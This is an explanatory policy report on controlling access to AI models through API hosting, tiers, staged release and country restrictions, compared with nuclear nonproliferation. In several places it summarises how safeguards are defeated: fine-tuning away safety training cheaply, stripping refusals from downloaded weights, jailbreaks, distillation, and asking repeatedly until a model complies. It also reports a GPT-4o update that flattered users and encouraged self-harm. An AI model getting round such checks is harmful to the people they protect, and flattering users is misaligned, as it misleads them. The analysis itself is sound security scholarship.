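# Tiered and delayed access to AI models as a tool of nonproliferation and geopolitical control

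## What it means to control access to an AI model

In November 2026 the US company Anthropic released one AI model under two names. It sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but organisations must apply for access and be approved.

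Access controls are rules by which a developer or a government decides who may use an AI model and on what terms. They can keep a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, away from people who would do harm with it. They can also determine which countries and companies can use the best models at all. Both uses are often called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy that only partly fits AI.

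### Weights and API access

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has the files containing them and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Most users of commercial models don't have the weights. They have API access, which means they send a request over the internet, and the provider runs the model on its servers and returns only the answer.

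The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of access levels ranging from full secrecy to full openness. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Anthropic offered Claude 4 over an API, and OpenAI also let GPT-5 customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A fully open-source release also includes the training code and data. The decisive step for access control is making the weights downloadable, because until then the provider handles every request on machines it owns or rents.

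A provider that keeps a model's weights to itself can still control how the model is used after release. It can check who its customers are, screen requests and answers, limit the volume of use, tighten safeguards quickly and close accounts. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days by default to monitor for safety, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A provider has none of these controls over weights that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three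 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but existing copies would still work.

Safeguards are also weak once people can download a model. Many are separate programs that filter the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone running the model on their own computer can leave them off. Refusals trained into the weights take slightly more effort to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes were enough. The developer cannot see any of this happen. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests partial remedies, such as putting hidden marks in a model's output or monitoring abuse of similar hosted models to infer how people use the downloadable ones. It concedes that these indirect signals do not fully replace direct monitoring.

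API access leaks as well. Gomes, who argues against relying on restriction, points to an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Users find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A customer can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation, which can pass on some of the original's capability. So hosting a model does not make it safe from misuse or copying. What hosting gives the provider is a next move: it can screen the fine-tuning jobs, patch the jailbreak or cut off the customer. (It cannot recall what a customer has already distilled.)

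A provider can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the current pair, for every customer after an order from the US government. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A hospital or bank that had built its systems on downloaded weights would have kept its copy. An API is useful for nonproliferation because access can be revoked, but a foreign customer might hesitate to depend on one for the same reason.

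### Four questions

Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, discusses access in terms of who, how and when in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. For sorting the controls now in use it helps to narrow the "how" to which capabilities a user gets, and to add geography, which gives four questions:

- Who may use the model? Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations in cyberdefence and the life sciences.
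- Which capabilities do they get? When users of Fable 5 asked about certain risky topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
- When do they get them? In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, to give people time to assess each version before the next.
- From where may they use it? Anthropic refuses service in certain countries, China among them, as Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) sets out.

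A single control usually settles several of these questions at once, and one answer can substitute for another. *Updating restrictions* shows how a rule about place can turn into a rule about people. Chinese companies had been avoiding the country ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so Anthropic extended it to any company more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever that company operates. The US order of June 2026 was based on nationality and covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

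When users get access can similarly depend on who they are. A US executive order, also of June 2026, provides for the government to preview the most capable models before any other trusted partner, giving all other users later access than the government. The preview is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

Developers can also tie access rules to how capable the model is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should narrow as capability and potential harm grow. It would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited educational models, require registration and identity checks for stronger ones, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes. The principle is appealing, and it also implies that fear of frontier systems is no reason to restrict weak ones. But it doesn't settle where to draw the lines or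 who draws them. Even well-meant restrictions block some legitimate uses. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and said that they would sometimes stop harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear nonproliferation means preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Countries that can enrich uranium or build a reprocessing plant do this partly by declining to sell the means to others. But withholding alone would give states without nuclear weapons little reason to cooperate, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 makes it part of a trade.

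The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not hand over weapons or help anyone else make them. The other states forgo such weapons under Article II, and under Article III they accept safeguards, the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Article III also bars every party from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with fissile material, or with equipment specially designed to make or process it, unless the material comes under those safeguards.

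In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for that purpose. Article VI obliges every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A state seeking the technology therefore knows what it must do to obtain it and who will check that it has complied.

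The trade is workable because a power station can run on imported fuel without its owner ever enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes those two steps as having no peaceful purpose. On that basis, the United States has pursued energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which they receive fuel and agree not to enrich.

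### Where the comparison with AI fails

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that the same few differences between the two technologies came up repeatedly.

The most basic difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models are easy to copy. Uranium is scarce and hard to process, and a country that gives some away has less. Model weights are digital files, so a country can share them at almost no cost and still keep the original. One of the works in Hatz's review observes that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to the release of trained weights. Several proposals therefore focus on hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict the most advanced AI chips to participating states,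 modeled on Article III of the NPT. Chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones, so they resemble fissile material more closely than software does, although inspectors cannot detect them by radiation. But a chip agreement mainly governs who can train a frontier model or run one at scale. Once somebody publishes the weights, a state outside the agreement can skip the training and run the model on whatever hardware it has.

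AI also lacks the convenient line between peaceful and military use that reactors have. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software for the bank's security team will find the same flaw for a thief. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues for similar reasons that the nuclear frame inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. An AI supplier cannot provide the peaceful technology and withhold the military one, so it has to sort users and requests one by one. This is slower and more error-prone than sorting materials, and it requires the supplier to know a good deal about its customers.

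Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, but private companies build the leading AI models and choose when to release them, often before regulators understand what the models can do. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), written by specialists in nuclear nonproliferation, describes these companies as able to alter global security faster than states can write rules. The companies also answer to investors and compete with one another, so they may gain or lose money when they decide whether a customer is too dangerous to serve.

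No treaty binds those who control access to AI models. At their 2026 review conference, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from the draft final document, then failed to agree on the document itself. Shaw and colleagues describe a conference in California that April, attended by more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies, which produced seven principles and plans for another meeting. An excluded country therefore has no equivalent of the treaty's Article IV, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. No inspector can certify its good behaviour, and there are no published conditions it could meet to become entitled to access. AI access controls withhold technology as the nuclear bargain does, but lack the provisions that gave other states a reason to accept that bargain.

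Hatz does not think such differences make the comparison useless. One instructive failure is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 and which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading in Hatz's review because the plan looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. On the same reading, a scheme that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to that country's rivals. Such a scheme may fail for that reason even if its proponents are sincere about safety.

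### Three aims

Access controls for AI invite the same suspicion, since they can serve at least three aims, each of which would exclude different users. Misuse prevention aims to stop harmful use by anyone, whatever their nationality, and would shut out a fraudster in Ohio. Strategic denial aims to keep a rival state behind, and would shut out a hospital in Beijing even if its plans were harmless. Commercial advantage means protecting the provider's business, and would shut out a competing laboratory in San Francisco.

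A single restriction can serve safety, strategic and commercial purposes at once. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 is a clear example because the company explained its reasons. It said that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use its models to build applications that end up in military or intelligence hands. This is an argument about harmful use, specifically by one set of governments. Anthropic also said that these companies could distil its models to advance their own AI development, which is a reason for strategic denial, and it wrote openly of serving "US and allied strategic interests". Finally, it said that they could "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic.

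Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). That makes a purely commercial motive harder to believe, though a firm might still accept the loss to keep a competitor from copying its product.

Motives can also be mixed when a company grants access instead of refusing it. A laboratory that lets the US government see its models early helps officials look for dangers, and Hurel points out that this can also give the laboratory an edge in winning government contracts. The reasons a company or ministry announces seldom show which aim was decisive. Better evidence is whom the control keeps out in practice, and whether it would survive if the danger went away and the advantage remained.

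## Structured access: offering the tool without handing over the model

In 2020 OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 only through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use freely available copies to mass-produce disinformation. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) treats this arrangement as an early example of a general method for deploying AI safely.

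### Lending the tool

Shevlane starts from the idea that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of model weights, and on a suitable computer they can also use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by political category. Publishing the file gives away both the information and the tool, but a developer who runs the model on its own servers can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the information. Laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way. They check that a sequence is safe before making it, and the customer never handles the machine.

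The method needs two sets of controls. One set, use controls, determines who may use the system and for what. A developer can build these into the software or into the procedures around it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool. Turning customers away keeps the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes, but the developer has to find out what its customers are doing.

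Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. Without them, users can undo the controls on use. If the developer removes the medical text and then publishes the weights and training code, a user can train the missing knowledge back in. The user can also rerun the training with a loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors) that no longer penalises unsafe behaviour. Vetting also fails without these controls, because anyone who can reproduce the system can pass it to people the developer never checked.

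### Why withholding part of a model does not work

Before structured access, AI researchers mostly debated which information to publish. Shevlane accepts that selective disclosure suits plain facts, such as how many nuclear warheads a country has, because the holder can reveal some and withhold others. Practical know-how is different because the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. A user either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it for anything.

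Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users were left with a model they couldn't use. Others found substitute code online and got the full chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane allows that people willing to go to that trouble may be more responsible on average, but this is a very imprecise way to choose users. OpenAI's decision to publish smaller versions of GPT-2 first had a similar defect, because the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news.

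Developers also cannot take back information they have published, and recipients can pass it on. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

Structured access can in principle cover models that run on the user's hardware. Shevlane reviews methods for encrypting weights so that a model performs well only with a secret key, and for adding weights that ruin its performance if anyone changes them. A driverless car's model may need such protection because the car can't rely on an internet connection. But the developer can't watch what happens on someone else's computer, and a determined attacker can work on the file directly.

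Cloud deployment avoids both problems and lets the developer change its rules as it learns. OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. It did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. (OpenAI later offered the public an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT. A developer can loosen its rules as easily as it can tighten them.)

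### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels, from the most developer control to the least.

A developer keeps full control of a fully closed system, which stays inside the organisation, as Google's image generator Imagen originally did. In a staged release, the developer loses control of whatever it has already released and can also lose control of the schedule. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

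Hosted access, such as Midjourney's image service, lets people type requests and see the results. The developer can no longer show the public only its best examples, though it still decides what the interface allows. An API gives outsiders more room to build products and run systematic tests, which can reveal some of what the developer has kept private. For example, the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by testing them through OpenAI's API.

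A developer that hosts its model can monitor and filter use and cut users off. It loses these abilities if it makes the weights downloadable. With a fully open release, which adds the training data and code, the developer also gives up control over reproduction and can no longer choose who gets the system.

Structured access sits in the middle of this range, at the hosted and API levels. A developer can also restrict who gets access, which Solaiman calls gating, whether it offers the model through hosting, an API or a download. Gating is least reliable with downloads, as Meta found. At the closed end, only the developer can study the system, which Solaiman counts as a loss to the public. Language models had become more closed since GPT-2, especially powerful ones from large companies.

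### Who decides

That trend underlies the main objection to structured access, that it concentrates power in the companies that build the models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that companies with access to the raw models would have an information advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a world where "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier". *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a fully closed model can leave cybersecurity defenders dependent on a vendor's private decisions about who gets it, and favours wider access for verified defenders, as in OpenAI's vetting programme.

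Shevlane anticipated the objection and replied that developers need not make these decisions. Governments could set standards for who gets access to which capabilities, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Independent civil society bodies could do the same. Shevlane also imagined a shared platform, a "GitHub for structured access", that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access to each. This would help university laboratories, which often cannot afford to run such a service themselves.

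Shevlane also doubted that open release spreads power in the way its supporters expect. People who download a model can use it as they like but have no say in how others use it, and those who are already powerful may benefit most. Selling handcuffs to the public does not give everyone the power to arrest, and employees cannot use workplace surveillance software on their boss. This argument works well against the claim that open release is democratic, but less well against Konwinski's complaint about permission, because researchers who have the weights can run their next experiment without anyone's approval.

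Governments have so far taken over only a small part of the decision about access. The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them. RUSI contrasts the Act's published legal basis with the classified threshold in the US preview scheme. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the scheduled start of enforcement, which could include recalls of models. But the Act does not say how far a company must reduce a risk, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out. California and New York have passed laws that make developers disclose what their frontier models can do, but these laws do not let regulators halt a release. All these rules supervise developers while letting them choose which customers get a dangerous capability.

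Anthropic made that choice alone in 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected operators of critical infrastructure. Just Security observed that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. The US order of June 2026 then showed that Washington could use export controls to cut off access, though this was not the accountable regulation Shevlane had in mind. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that risk measures can also serve as political leverage over industry, and argues that access restrictions should be judged by their effect on democratic accountability as well as on technical grounds. Moving the decision from a company to a state may just concentrate power in the state instead.

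### Tiers run by regulators

The recent paper *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes taking decisions about access away from developers. National AI safety institutes would assign each system to one of three tiers, ranging from educational models to frontier ones. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards for internet protocols.

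The institute would place a system on four scales and give it the highest tier that any of them indicates:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences of the domain, usage and safety)

Capability covers training compute, benchmark scores and especially tests for dangerous abilities. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. The usage and safety scale combines the developer's stated purpose with evidence that the safeguards work. The highest result determines the tier, so a developer cannot get a powerful model into the educational tier just by stating an educational purpose.

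The same rule can also restrict weak systems. A weak model offered for operational use in aviation would be placed in the top tier because of its purpose, so the public could not download its weights. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's principle that fear of frontier systems should not lead to restrictions on less risky ones.

The proposal also describes a ceiling on the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads. The ceiling falls as capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. The proposal gives no formula for how fast the ceiling falls and no test score that would move a model from the middle tier to the top one. It also doesn't explain how an organisation would prove a "legitimate need" for frontier access, or where it could appeal if an institute refused. Regulators in different countries would have to coordinate,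 but the proposal doesn't specify how. It acknowledges that restricting frontier models concentrates capability, a problem that a broad middle tier and frontier access for vetted researchers and auditors would reduce but not remove.

### What outside evaluators need

Any regulator that assigned tiers would need trustworthy evidence of what models can do. Outside evaluators can supply it, but an ordinary API is poorly suited to testing because refusals and filters hide what a model could do if someone got around them, and query limits can leave too few answers for reliable statistics.

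Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out three levels of better access:

- At AL1, or black-box access, evaluators send inputs and study the outputs. Even here they can benefit from a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and from the model's raw written reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from an inability.
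- AL2, or grey-box access, adds some of the internals. Log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to pick each word, give more precise estimates than repeated sampling. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss.
- AL3, or white-box access, opens the model's internal calculations to full inspection and alteration.

Access levels also cover information about the model. An evaluator who knows what was in the training data, or how the developer ran its own tests, can look for what those tests missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) reports that, in practice, outside evaluators mostly get black-box access at the developer's discretion.

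Developers have a real reason for caution, because much of what helps an evaluator would also help a thief. Hurel and colleagues mapped these dangers for RUSI in an access–risk matrix, which sets types of access against types of security risk. "High" means that the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, and "medium" that it helps substantially. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Type of access | Stealing the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Causing real-world harm |
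|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | High |

The ratings rest on published research, reported incidents and the judgement of experts, some of them from frontier laboratories. Google supported the project, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Sending queries is rated among the least risky types of access overall but high for the risk of bypassing safeguards. Every paying customer can already send queries, so a developer gains little security by limiting evaluators to them. Permission to change the model is harder to decide on, because it is rated the riskiest type of access and evaluators need it for fine-tuning.

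Structured access can reduce that risk. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them on the model and return the results. Charnock and colleagues propose interfaces that allow deeper tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues add ordinary cybersecurity measures, such as credentials that expire and logs of each session. Developers would still have to trust evaluators. An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several companies could carry secrets between them.

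Evaluators also need time. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is enough time to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses in a model, but seldom enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period could delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it sells.

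## Staged release and how long a delay can last

Staged release is one way to gain more time for testing. OpenAI tried it with GPT-2 in 2019 and published a detailed record of what it learned.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It had trained four versions of different sizes, measured by their number of parameters, another word for weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI released them over nine months, smallest first:

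| Month in 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The first announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for people building detectors |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased versions with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI expected to find problems in the smaller ones while the potential harm was still low. Between releases, four universities and institutes studied versions that were not yet public. They worked either under a non-commercial contract or through a secure interface that returned only the model's text.

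Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed articles written by GPT-2. They gave it the opening of a New York Times article, let it write the rest and picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was around 75%, statistically similar to the real article. In a second test, the researchers didn't pick the best samples by hand, which is closer to how a spammer would work. The three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest. OpenAI said the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the largest. It was asking how much harm that version would add to what people could already download, which is a narrower question than whether the model was dangerous.

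The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the model produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy to be useful in practice, because so much text is posted online. A site that checked a million human-written posts and got 5% of them wrong would falsely flag 50,000 posts as machine-generated.

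OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they were writing code to do it, and most seemed to understand little of the technology. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss the groups most likely to have the means and motive, such as state-sponsored hackers, because they are the hardest to observe.

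By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after discussions with researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the method and released a small version. By November, others had released models larger than GPT-2, so the final stage of the delay did little to restrict access to models of that size. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

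Some critics suspected from the start that OpenAI's caution was publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is. The phrase was still in headlines nine months later, as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI's research partnerships and its willingness to publish unexciting results suggest that the caution was more than a stunt, though a company can be cautious and still welcome attention. But OpenAI believed that press coverage had also prompted much of the forum talk about misuse.

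Nobody can say whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm. OpenAI observed that it was still difficult to get convincing messages from GPT-2 consistently without human supervision. This suggests that the model was too weak to be of much use to a propagandist, in which case an immediate release would probably have been just as uneventful.

### What the time is for

Delaying a release does not make the capability less dangerous, so the value of a delay depends on what people do in the meantime. The developer can test the model's safeguards and repair the weak ones. People who run software, hospitals or elections can fix the weaknesses that the model would help someone attack. Institutions can also change their habits, and OpenAI hoped the public would learn to trust online text a little less.

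These jobs take different amounts of time. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. The 12 days before Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022 were too few for such research to produce much.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, and planned only a short delay before releasing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

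Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with another Chinese model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers overcame the refusals just by asking again a few times.

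Time spent on a model's safeguards before an open-weight release has little lasting value because users can remove them afterwards, whereas repairs to the software that attackers would target do last. Anthropic followed this logic with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release. The company instead gave it to chosen defenders through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

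### What ends a delay

A developer can decide when a delay starts, but other people often decide when it ends. A delay can end when another developer independently builds the same capability, as happened with GPT-2. This happened again in April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability so far in both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short, but GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still screen its users. A capability can spread to several companies and stay behind access controls, provided they all keep those controls.

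A single developer can permanently break that condition for everyone at once by releasing a model's weights. This is why most measurements of how fast AI spreads compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones.

Theft can end a delay without anyone noticing. If a thief posts the weights online, at least the defenders know that they must hurry. A spy agency that steals the weights and keeps quiet leaves them working to a timetable that no longer applies. (Distillation is a slower and less complete way of getting at a rival's capability, and it needs no break-in.)

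### How far behind the open models are

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in one developer's model and its availability from others. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index that combines many tests into one score. It takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

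That figure of about three months grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The 93 days measure how dated the best downloadable model had become a month after Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The gap at release was 64 days, which is more relevant to how long a delay can last because it is how long that level of ability was available only from closed models. The gap at release has also varied a good deal. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

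Other groups use different measures. The research organisation Epoch AI has an index of overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a second Epoch AI index, made only from cybersecurity tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for the closed models most similar to an earlier Z.ai model. AISI used a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. It also ran tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

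| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of the leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
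| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The spread is partly due to the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. One likely explanation is that developers train on public questions or similar material, which raises a model's score more than its ability. In AISI's tests, open models were closer to the frontier on short tasks than on the long attacks needed to break into a company without expert help. AISI puts less weight on the lag on long attacks, which comes from fewer tests.

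The trend is also uncertain. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the lag in cybersecurity has shrunk. For overall ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026, a slight increase.

All these lags start from the day a closed model became publicly available. If the developer first gave the model to a small group, the lag understates the time defenders had. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not sell a model of that generation to the public until it released Fable 5 in June. GLM-5.3's weights were published in late August, a little under five months after the announcement and less than three months after the public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached a given score earlier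 with private models. That earlier period helps defenders only if the laboratory uses the unreleased model on their behalf.

A capability also becomes cheaper as it spreads. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost just over a dollar, though that model didn't get as far. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less before.

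### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much a few months of early access to a new AI model can help defenders. Suppose they use it to search their software for flaws, and take four months on average to find any given flaw. Suppose also that search times follow an exponential distribution, so an undiscovered flaw has the same chance of being found in the next month no matter how long defenders have already searched. They then find many flaws quickly and a few only after a long time. Each flaw takes one month to fix once found.

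If attackers get an equally capable model after W months, defenders are safe only from the flaws they found by month W − 1. The share of flaws they fix in time is

share = 1 − exp(−(W − 1)/4)

for any W above one month. A window of six months gives 1 − exp(−5/4), or about 71%. A window of three months gives 1 − exp(−2/4), or about 39%. Halving the window costs nearly half the protection, and the lags measured in 2026 cover both cases.

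A fix also protects nobody until users install it. If installation takes two months more, defenders must find a flaw three months before the window closes:

| Attackers get the capability after | Users install fixes at once | Installation takes two more months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 53% |
| 3 months | 39% | 0% |
| 2 months | 22% | 0% |

The last row could describe a case in which a developer plans a six-month delay but someone steals the weights after two months. The share of flaws fixed in time then drops from 71% to 22%. If the weights leaked after 12 days, as Stable Diffusion's did, defenders would not have finished any repairs.

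To fix 90% of the flaws, defenders would need a little over ten months, longer than any lag in the cybersecurity measurements above. If more searchers or better tools cut the average search from four months to two, a three-month window would be enough to fix 63% of flaws. But faster searching can create a backlog at the next step. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that AI makes it easy to report possible flaws, while the people who check the reports and write and ship patches remain scarce. If the backlog stretched each repair from one month to three, faster searching would not get any flaws fixed within a three-month window.

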